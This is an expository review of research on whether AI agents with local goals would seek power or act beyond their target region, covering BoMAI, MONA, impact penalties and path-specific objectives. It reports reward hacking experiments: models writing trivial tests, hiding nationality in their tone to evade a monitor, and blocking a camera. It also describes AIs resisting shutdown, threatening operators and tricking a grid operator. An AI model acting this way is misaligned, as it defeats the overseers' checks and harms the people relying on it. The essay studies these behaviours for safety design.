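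The obvious reply to the bank robbery analogy is that a maximizer indifferent to everything outside its target region has none of the values that restrain Thorstad. He would agree that such an agent is dangerous, but he doubts anyone has shown that AIs will be so indifferent to consequences. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

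This is some evidence that developers don't have to write a complete list of an AI's values by hand. But what a model says about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. This case is also unusually easy, since almost anyone can see that giving everyone cancer is wrong. A room AI is more likely to face routine decisions about felling trees and buying electricity, where the harm is less obvious.

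Thorstad also criticizes attempts to prove that AIs will seek power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result about agents that move between states and collect rewards. Roughly, if one action leads to more options than another, it is optimal under at least as many ways of distributing rewards among the states. A switched-off agent stays in one state for ever, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most ways of distributing the rewards.

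In reply, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of distributing rewards favour going there. Either designers can make AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would realize that Dreamland's many states are all much the same, in which case we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states.

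A local goal makes this problem worse for the counting argument. The room AI gives the same score to every arrangement of the world in which the room is warm, so most of what it could do with more power wouldn't change the score, much like the options in Dreamland. But it would still have an ordinary reason to avoid shutdown if nobody else would keep the room warm, because it can't run the heater while switched off.

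### Can we rank options by power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that AIs will seek power. He treats an agent's options as lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He then considers a random agent, which maximizes expected utility. We know nothing about its goals except that it doesn't value all outcomes equally.

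If one position gives an agent every lottery that a second position does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as an all-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

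But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that we can't always rank such options by power without knowing more about the agent's goals. In a version of his proof with ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

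| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can promote one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good and nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first option and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second, so no ranking of the options by power predicts what both agents will do.

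Once the AI has a battery and good insulation, almost any course of events leaves the room warm, so the AI resembles the easy-to-please agent. This suggests that a local agent like this one has reason to want the power to prevent a few bad outcomes, such as a long blackout, but much less reason to want the power to arrange the world in some particular way.

However, Tarsney's result depends on our not knowing the agent's goal. If we know that the room AI maximizes the probability of warmth, we can rank its options by that probability without asking which gives it more power. His result therefore shows that we can't always predict what an AI will do from the general usefulness of power, but not that this AI won't act outside the room.

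Defenders of instrumental convergence can also point to Tarsney's exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, including a warm room, and coming very close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects his positive results to be more informative about AIs with a good chance of getting such power. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has large downsides. The first exception fits an AI with a one-year goal for the room, but not one that has to protect the room for a million years and has almost no chance of doing so with a battery.

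### Goals that apply only in ordinary circumstances

These calculations assume that the AI judges every possible action, however strange, by how likely it makes success. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that an AI's goal may not apply to every possible action. His example is someone who wants a coffee and could make getting one 1% more likely by ordering ten. They might decline because they want to save money, but they might also decline because they thought of their goal as just getting a coffee, not as maximizing the probability of getting one.

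He gives a more extreme example, in which his goal is to put a cup on a table. If this somehow required achieving world peace first, he would decide that he had run into a crazy edge case and give up, rather than adopt world peace as a subgoal. He attributes this to the fact that concepts depend on their context and people can tell when the context has changed dramatically, rather than to having safe values.

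Ngo contrasts such small-scale goals with broadly scoped ones, which he pictures as carrying a mental tag to ignore the context. He admits that "large-scale" may be a poor name for broadly scoped goals, since the difference lies partly in how the agent thinks about its goal. A goal can be broadly scoped even if its target region is small, as with "Keep this room at 20 °C whatever it takes", which concerns only a few dozen cubic metres. An AI with a small-scale version of this goal would turn up the heater and perhaps call an electrician, but the goal wouldn't give it a reason to rebuild the national grid.

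The kind of goal an AI has may depend on its training. Ngo considers an AI that receives a reward whenever it solves a mathematics problem and never has a chance to acquire resources. Its behaviour in training fits both the goal of solving problems by any available means and the goal of solving them by thinking. We shouldn't assume it has the first goal just because we said we were giving it the goal of solving problems.

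Ngo himself provides material for two good replies. The first is that goals learned in a narrow setting can become much broader. People evolved in small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. The second is that developers have reason to encourage broader goals. A coding AI that gave up whenever a problem looked unusual would be of limited use, and a company that wanted an AI chief executive would need it to consider distant consequences over many years. Carlsmith adds that an AI could develop an unlimited time horizon by accident, for instance if it interpreted harmlessness as minimizing harm even in the distant future.

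Ngo's suggestion still matters because it undermines a hasty inference in the argument for outside action. An action could make a warm room more likely without the AI's goal giving it a reason to take that action. A developer would have to find out how the goal extends to situations that never came up in training, and Ngo says he is quite uncertain what will happen by default.

### Tiny probabilities and other values

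An agent might also act only locally because it ignores tiny probabilities. Suppose the room AI treats any chance of 1 in 100,000 or less as zero. Once local measures have reduced the chance of failure to that level, it sees nothing to gain by acting farther away. Unlike an agent that stops at a success rate its designer considers good enough, it still tries to maximize its chance of success, but it ignores the smallest dangers.

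This works less well when there are many small dangers. Fifty independent threats of 1 in 200,000 each add up to a threat of about 1 in 4,000. An AI that assesses them separately ignores all fifty, but it may act if it assesses them together. So its behavior can depend on whether it lists "power failure" as one threat or divides it into fifty causes. The same problem arises with time, because small yearly risks add up over a long horizon.

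Ignoring tiny probabilities can also make an agent bolder. If the AI hides its actions so well that they have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of provoking a fatal response, it treats this induced threat as zero too. It would then take any outside action that reduced a danger large enough for it to notice.

An AI's other values are a more dependable reason for restraint. Over a one-year horizon, even a very slight concern for the trees was enough to save them. Carlsmith stresses that we have to consider all of an AI's motivations together, including its objections to particular methods such as lying.

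The usual reply is that a capable AI will find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out. It might object to lying, for example, but define lying so narrowly that it can still mislead people. Carlsmith takes this seriously but thinks it may not be so hard to prevent in practice, if developers have good control over what an AI objects to and can rule out deception, manipulation, hacking and anything else people would disapprove of. The room AI would have trouble finding a harmful plan that such a list allows, because most of what could make its target more secure is either harmless, like paying for a larger battery, or already forbidden.

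## Do a sealed room and a time limit remove the reason to act outside?

A designer can try to arrange an AI's surroundings and rewards so that acting outside gains it nothing, rather than rely on its scruples. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical design that does this, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). "Boxed" refers to a sealed room, and "myopic" means that the agent counts only rewards in the near future. Two of the three researchers later helped describe the agent that builds a fortress around its own camera, and BoMAI is meant to be an exception to that reasoning.

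### One room, one operator, one episode

The agent runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A time limit stops an episode from lasting forever.

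The agent chooses actions that maximize the reward it expects in the rest of the current episode. If the episode has m steps, numbered from 0, and the agent is at step j, this value is

V = E[r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)]

where r_j is the reward at step j, and E is the average over what the agent's model of the world predicts, given everything that has happened so far. Rewards from later episodes aren't in the sum.

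During the episode, the agent's text affects the operator and the rest of the room, which determine its reward. After the episode's last reward, the door opens and the operator leaves, and may then act on what the agent wrote. The results can change the rewards in the next episode, but the agent doesn't count those. A plan to gain power outside would therefore be useless to the agent, because the rewards it counts would be fixed before the plan could begin.

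Cohen and colleagues include a human operator so that the agent can also work on things that are hard to score automatically, such as a promising research agenda. The operator isn't there for safety, and for simple tasks a program could give the rewards instead.

### What the agent has to believe

BoMAI acts on a model of the world that it has to learn from experience, and that model may not match the room. The computer stores each reward in its memory, which somebody could conceivably alter after the door had opened. The agent might consider two models. In one, its reward is the number the operator gave, and in the other, it is the number that ends up in the memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit the agent's experience perfectly. An agent that used the second model would see a reason to influence events after the operator left, even though its rewards for the episode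 were already fixed.

The agent with the camera faced a similar ambiguity between the number on the box and the number its camera recorded. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave well.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the model it considers most probable and plans with that one alone. An agent that averaged over all its models would give the second model at least a little weight. Altering the memory would be the only way its effects on the outside world could change its reward, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of that working could give a maximizer a reason to try, as long as trying didn't reduce its reward inside the room. An agent that plans with a single model has no such reason if it picks the right one.

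### A penalty on memory

Cohen and colleagues steer the agent towards the right model by adjusting its prior, the probability it gives each model before seeing any evidence. Each model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer, that reads the agent's actions and outputs predicted observations and rewards. During an episode, the machine can use only a small memory of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but can't output rewards.

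An accurate model can leave the outside world unchanged during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory is plentiful. A model in which later tampering changes the reward has to output the rewards before the episode ends. It would therefore have to compute in advance, with the small memory available during the episode, what the operator will do outside and how that will affect the computer.

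The prior gives less weight to models that use extra memory. In the 2019 version, a model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less probable at the start, and if β is 0.1, ten billion times. When two models predict the agent's experience equally well, that experience doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, so the one that uses less memory stays more probable. In an extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the prior also counts the machine's internal states, because a machine can store information in those too. Doubling the number of states lowers a model's initial weight as much as adding one cell.

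In the safety proof, a model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The proof assumes that any non-benign model that is sufficiently accurate needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. If that assumption holds, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

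This result gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, and no probability for any particular β. For the period before the agent becomes safe, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible because the rule about the door is simple and a human can demonstrate it repeatedly. But they also expect an operator who wants help with cancer to give the agent a lot of data about cancer, so an agent with useful work to do could learn about the outside world quite quickly.

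They roughly tested the memory assumption using a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the neural networks that scored above the median and picked the one whose widest layer was smallest, using that width as a measure of memory. They then compared the width with how many numbers describe the task's state. The width was 8 for a pendulum described by three numbers, and 1,600 for a two-legged walker on difficult ground described by 24. The trend was uneven. The width was only 400 for an easier walking task with the same 24 numbers, and 20 for a car on a hill described by two.

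This evidence only weakly supports the assumption. People chose the sizes of these networks, which may be larger than necessary. A network can also be good at a task without predicting how its surroundings will develop. Moreover, the assumption compares two models of the same room, one of which also includes outside events. Cohen and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

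### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI also has to become good at its tasks without dangerous experiments. In some episodes, a human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses all the actions. The probability of such an episode is a constant η times the information the agent expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1.

In their theorem on exploration, Cohen and colleagues prove that if we square this probability for every episode and add up the squares, the expected total is finite. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it asks for less help as it expects to learn less. The probability can't stay at 10%, for example, because every hundred episodes would then add 1 to the total. It could fall as 1/i, where i is the episode number, and the mentor would then lead about 7 of the first thousand episodes and 14 of the first million. They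 also prove that the agent eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor does.

The upper limit on the total is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model of the world. A smaller β makes benign models more likely in the end, but it also reduces the true model's weight if that model needs a lot of memory. This harsher penalty on memory could therefore make the AI rely on the mentor for much longer.

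All of this requires the true model to be among those the agent considers, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. Its designers describe it as "wildly intractable" and hope that its safety features can be added to a practical AI later. The room and the episodes might carry over fairly easily, but the memory penalty would be harder, because a neural network doesn't usually keep a list of separate world-models whose memory use a designer could measure.

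They also worry about how well the agent would do its work. The agent has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. They suggest that if an answer turns out to be wrong, a team could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. The time limit helps because the agent gains nothing in the new episode from defending what it wrote in an old one.

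A more serious worry is that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can affect the outside only through what the operator does after leaving the room, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing. But the operator has to recognize the threat first, and doing nothing also means discarding any useful work the agent produced in that episode.

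### Separating the room from the time limit

Suppose the room AI works in one-hour episodes, and the operator gives it one point of reward for every minute the room is at 19 °C or above. It is freezing outside, the room starts at 20 °C, and the power fails after 20 minutes. The room takes about half an hour to cool to 19 °C, so if the operator stays, the AI gets about 50 points. If the operator leaves immediately to find an electrician, the episode ends and the AI gets 20. Under the BoMAI rules, the AI has no reason to send the operator for help, even though the next episode will begin in a cold room.

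If we keep the sealed room but let the AI count all future rewards, it gains a reason to send the operator to get the power restored and have the trees by the line felled, because a warm room in the following weeks is worth more than the 30 points it loses now. The room prevents the AI from acting outside while the door is closed, but the AI can still make plans for the operator to carry out later. A door that never opened would prevent that too, but then nobody outside could use the AI's work.

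We could also remove only the clock and keep the rule that opening the door ends the rewards. The AI would have no reason to start projects outside, but as long as it expected more reward, it would have reason to keep the operator in the room. The clock limits how much it can gain by delaying the operator.

Suppose we keep the one-hour limit but give the AI an internet connection. When the power fails, it has 40 minutes in which outside action could help. It might pay for an emergency generator, or persuade the grid operator to reconnect its district before one with a hospital. It would gain nothing by felling trees for next winter. An outside action is useful only if its effects can leave the room and return before the hour ends. This condition is stricter than the one that defines the causal past. In the Game of Life, 44,000 outside cells could affect a 10 × 10 target within 100 steps,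 but only 12,000 of them are close enough for an influence to travel from the target to them and back in that time. Distance is less of an obstacle on Earth, because a message can reach the other side of the planet and bring back a reply in under a second. The time limit is therefore much more likely to rule out a slow project than a distant one.

| Design | When the power fails after 20 minutes | When the AI expects a power failure next month |
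|---|---|---|
| Sealed room, all future rewards count | It can do nothing outside until the door opens, but has reason to send the operator for help | It has reason to get the operator to prevent the failure |
| One-hour limit, internet connection | It has reason to seek any outside help that can arrive within 40 minutes | It has no reason to act |
| Sealed room and one-hour limit | It has reason to use only what is in the room, such as a battery | It has no reason to act |

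With both restrictions, the AI has no reason to act outside if it believes the facts about its situation. The definition of a benign model rules out any path from the AI's actions, through the outside world, to its reward, which is enough to remove the incentive. But the target is still exposed to outside events that the AI had no part in causing, such as a storm that cuts the power. If the room stored a vaccine, someone else would still need to look after its electricity.

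The time limit has another drawback for maintenance goals. Over ten years, or about 87,600 hours, an AI with a one-hour limit would never gain anything by ordering insulation that will arrive next week, or even by saving battery charge for the next hour. If we want the AI to prepare for the future without making it care about the future, the foresight has to come from something other than its goal.

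### Short horizons in trained systems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let an overseer provide the foresight. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that increase the present reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA trains the agent to maximize only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

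where s is the current situation, a is the action, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on. An overseer could approve of ordering insulation, for example, and the AI would then have a reason to order it even though its own horizon ended with that step.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its present action but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later states and rewards, up to the end of the episode.

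Their first experiment resembles the codebase example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received a reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests, often all with the same correct output, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on those tests. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, and the result held across ten training runs of each.

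In the second experiment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to get past the monitor by hiding the nationality in its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped sharply and the MONA model's didn't.

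The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, while agents that optimized over one step didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did the task without blocking the camera.

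*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, gives exact figures from data the original team released. An ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. These results depended on an overseer that always gave the right approval, so Heath replaced it with classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best agent trained this way also never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

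That zero is hard to interpret because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box may not have learned to block a camera either. Longer training could produce a useful and safe agent, or it could cause the hacking to return.

### What the overseer can see

What the approval is based on matters as much as the short horizon. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this led the copy to make decisions that scored well. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand, not on how it turns out. If the room AI's overseer waited to see whether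 the room stayed warm before approving an action, the AI would again have reason to do anything that kept the room warm, including things the overseer never noticed.

Training with MONA makes an agent less capable in some ways. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would have trouble learning a move like that, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend training existing systems this way, because they thought the risks were still small enough for developers to find and correct reward hacking as it appeared. They also note that MONA only removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. A model that acquired long-term aims some other way might still pursue them.

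These experiments support the claim that a short horizon removes some incentives in trained systems, but none of them involved an agent that could protect its target by acting elsewhere. MONA has a time limit but no sealed room, so it does not restrict what an agent can do in one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still cheat in its second step by writing a program that listed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small for an agent to do unacceptable harm within it. That may be difficult for a room AI with an email account, because a single message could be enough to hire someone to fell 10,000 trees.

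## Can an agent be made to limit its effects outside the target region?

BoMAI and MONA shorten an AI's horizon. Other designs instead change a different premise of the argument that a maximizer with a local goal will act far away. A designer can penalize outside effects, so that the agent is no longer indifferent to them, or make the agent disregard any gain from influencing a chosen part of the world, such as the power grid. The designer can also build an agent that doesn't search for the most effective plan, or one that lacks the resources and permissions to act outside the target region.

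To compare these designs, suppose a stormy winter is coming, and there is a 10% chance that a power cut will outlast the battery in the vaccine room. The AI has thought of four plans.

| Plan | Chance that the vaccine survives |
|---|---|
| Rely on the present battery | 90% |
| Buy a second battery | 97% |
| Have the trees beside the power line felled | 99% |
| Trick the grid operator into cutting off a hospital's district first | 99.9% |

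A maximizer that cares only about the vaccine would trick the grid operator.

### Putting a cost on outside effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an AI that pursues an ordinary goal while leaving the rest of the world much as it would have been without the AI. It maximizes

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is the size of its impact and μ is the weight on that impact. The score u has a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while R has no upper limit. The AI therefore can't make up for unlimited damage by doing its task slightly better.

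This suits local goals such as the vaccine room's, because the change people want is small. A low-impact AI would refuse to help deflect an asteroid from the Earth, so that goal needs a workaround. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs, each of which works out one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each AI cares only about what happens if the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs therefore give their coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid.

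To measure R, they compare the world in which the AI is switched on with one in which it never was. They would describe each world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, hoping that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one complete list of values for these quantities.

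This version would give felling the trees a very low score. Suppose the list records whether the trees are standing and which of a million equally likely kinds of weather occurs. Felling the trees makes every list with standing trees impossible, but each of those lists had only a 1 in a million chance, so R is 1 in a million. If we instead add up the differences over all the lists, felling the trees gets the maximum score, but so does delivering one battery if the list records deliveries.

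Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several other measures, but they offer only thought experiments and don't settle on one. Six years later, Naiff and Goel's review of such proposals, *Low-impact agency* (2023), still called a formal definition of low impact elusive.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested impact penalties in small simulated grids. Their measure, relative reachability, depends on what the agent makes harder to reach. Let R(x; s) be close to 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s quickly, and 0 if it can't get there at all. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

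max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where the baseline is the state chosen for comparison.

In one test, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. After either push, the agent can't restore the exact earlier arrangement, because it ends up on the other side of the box. A simpler penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, was therefore at its maximum for both routes, and the agent took the shortest one. Relative reachability penalized the push into the corner more, because that push puts more states out of reach, and the agent took the longer route. We would likewise want the room AI to be penalized more for felling 10,000 trees than for felling one.

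Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than these grids, because it requires comparing every pair of states.

### Which world should the agent be compared with?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. *Penalizing side effects* included tests on two more grids, each with a conveyor belt, which showed how the choice of baseline can go wrong.

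| Baseline | What the agent did in the grid | What the room AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | Took a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry person could eat it | Stop a landowner from felling trees for timber |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Took a vase off the belt, collected its reward, then put the vase back to break | Save the vaccine during a power cut, collect its reward, then let the vaccine spoil |
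| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these | Neither of these, if it can predict the delayed effects of each action |

The first baseline is especially bad for an AI with a local goal. It gives the AI a second maintenance goal, to keep everything the penalty covers as it was on the first day. The target region of that goal could be the whole country, so a penalty meant to limit the AI's actions outside its original region would give it new reasons to act there.

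With the second baseline, the agent undoes its own success. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty as long as the vase is intact. The third baseline avoids this because it penalizes each action only once, when the agent takes it.

But many actions have delayed effects. If the room AI signs a contract today to have trees felled next month, the forest looks the same today whether or not the AI signs. The designer therefore has to compare the predicted future if the AI signs and then does nothing more with the predicted future if it doesn't sign.

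Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee inside would spill, so a penalty measured against doing nothing wouldn't apply to spilling the coffee. Similarly, if the room AI stopped running the heater, the pipes might freeze and flood the flat below. The AI would then receive no penalty for an action that flooded the flat.

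### Where felling trees stops paying

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. Let Q_i(s, a) be how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve from state s if it first took action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes the total, over time, of

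R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the main task and λ is the weight of the penalty. The division makes the penalty a share of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing.

Their main experiment used five small grids, each allowing a different mistake: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet moving towards a person. An ordinary agent made the first three mistakes. An AUP agent that planned ahead made none, although the designers had generated its auxiliary goals at random and never told it what counted as a side effect. In trials with different settings, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

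To apply the formula to the vaccine room, let the main reward be the chance that the vaccine survives, and choose three auxiliary goals: trees standing, energy stored and money in the bank. If the AI does nothing, it could achieve 10 points on each, or 30 in total. Buying a second battery lowers the money score to 9.8 and raises the energy score to 10.1, a total change of 0.3 points, or 1% of the 30. Felling trees lowers the tree score to 5 and the money score to 9, a total change of 6 points, or 20%.

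| Plan | Penalty before weighting | Score if λ = 0.05 | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the present battery | 0 | 0.900 | **0.900** | **0.900** |
| Buy a second battery | 0.01 | 0.970 | **0.965** | 0.870 |
| Have the trees felled | 0.20 | **0.980** | 0.890 | −1.010 |

With a penalty weight λ of 0.05, the AI has the trees felled. With 0.5 it buys the battery, and with 10 it does neither. Felling raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points over buying the battery but adds 0.19 to the penalty, so the AI stops choosing it once λ exceeds 0.02/0.19, or about 0.105. It stops buying the battery once λ exceeds 7, so any weight between about 0.105 and 7 gives the result we want.

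A designer who doesn't know these numbers might start with a very large weight and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this can be dangerous, because the AI may go straight from doing nothing to causing a disaster. This could happen with a different measure that also counts the factory order, delivery and invoice that result from buying a battery. If that measure gave the purchase a penalty of 0.18 instead of 0.01, the AI wouldn't buy the battery at any weight. It would do nothing until λ fell below 0.45, and then have the trees felled.

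A weight that works for one winter may also be too low for a longer goal. Suppose burying the power line has a penalty of 0.2 and would raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points this winter, or by 40 points over a century. With λ at 0.5, the weighted penalty is 0.1, which is more than the gain of 0.02 but less than the gain of 0.4, so the agent would bury the line only if it had the longer goal.

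Suppose the AI also considers tricking the grid operator. That plan needn't affect the trees, the stored energy or the money, so its penalty may be zero. Its score would then be 0.999 at every weight, higher than any other plan's. A designer could add an auxiliary goal about the hospital, but only if they foresaw the need for it. Random goals solved this problem in the gridworlds, where every goal covered a small number of possible states. It is much less clear how to generate random goals that cover a whole country, including the order in which its grid operators cut off districts.

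The penalty counts improvements in the agent's abilities as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue far more goals than one that is about to be shut down, so agents using versions of AUP that penalized only losses disabled the switch. But counting improvements also penalizes the agent for preventing harm. If the room AI noticed that a line was about to fail, warning the operator might keep a whole town supplied. That is a large change compared with doing nothing, so the AI would be penalized for the warning but not for staying silent.

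A penalty that limits one AI's effects might not limit the combined effects of many. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. For example, if ten thousand room AIs each bought a second battery, the hospital might be unable to buy one.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to scores other than attainable utilities and adjusts the weight λ while the system is running. It adjusts λ with conformal methods, statistical techniques that correct a threshold as results come in to keep the error rate near a chosen level. These methods give a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. That would suit a coding AI that makes thousands of small edits, provided someone can recognize the bad ones. It is less reassuring for an action such as cutting down a forest, where even one mistake may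 be unacceptable.

### Removing the gain from controlling the grid

An impact penalty lowers the AI's score if it changes the grid. A designer could instead arrange for the AI to gain nothing by changing it, but this requires knowing which parts of the world the AI might have reason to control.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, work this out from a drawing. A causal influence diagram shows the agent's decisions, the things it is trying to maximize, and the other variables that matter, with arrows for causal influence. A simple diagram for the room has two routes from the AI's action to its score:

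action → heater → temperature → score

action → grid → heater → temperature → score

The storm also has an arrow to the grid, but no route from the action passes through the storm. In a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a route of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its score. By this rule, the AI may have an incentive to control the grid. It would have no incentive to control a street lamp outside that affected nothing in the room, even if there were an arrow from its action to the lamp.

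BoMAI's sealed room cuts the arrow from the action to the grid during an episode. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the arrow in the world but remove it from the calculation that the agent maximizes. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

E[U(a, Z_d)]

where U is its score and Z_d is the state the grid would have been in if the agent had taken a default action d. The actual effect of a on the grid doesn't enter into the calculation.

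If the default is to leave the grid alone, the chance of a long power cut stays at 10% in the calculation, whatever the AI does. Felling the trees and tricking the operator help only through the grid, so each plan scores 90%, the same as relying on the existing battery. The second battery helps while the grid is down, so it still scores 97%, and the AI buys it. The designer doesn't have to decide how bad it is to fell a tree or cut off a hospital.

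In their first experiment, an agent wants an ice cream, and a person is standing on the shortest path to it. The long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path gives 10, but only if the agent first pushes the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. Likewise, the room AI would use a more reliable grid if the power company improved it, but it would have no reason to cause the improvement.

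The designer has to list the right variables to hold fixed. If the AI took a hospital's backup generator, the electricity would reach the heater without passing through the grid, so a calculation that holds only the grid fixed would still reward the theft. The designer also has to estimate how the grid would have behaved under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't establish these effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

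Removing the incentive doesn't make the AI careful, either. Charging two batteries during the evening peak might overload the local line and cause a power cut. The AI wouldn't count that against its plan, even if the power cut then spoiled the vaccine, because its calculation ignores its effects on the grid. Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as safe only for stable variables, meaning that actions not intended to change them are unlikely to do harm. Their example of stability is a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

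Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. In a simulation, systems recommended articles to users, who became more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective reduced this drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes somewhat. A large grid can probably withstand one careless room AI, but perhaps not a hundred thousand that all charge their batteries after the same storm warning.

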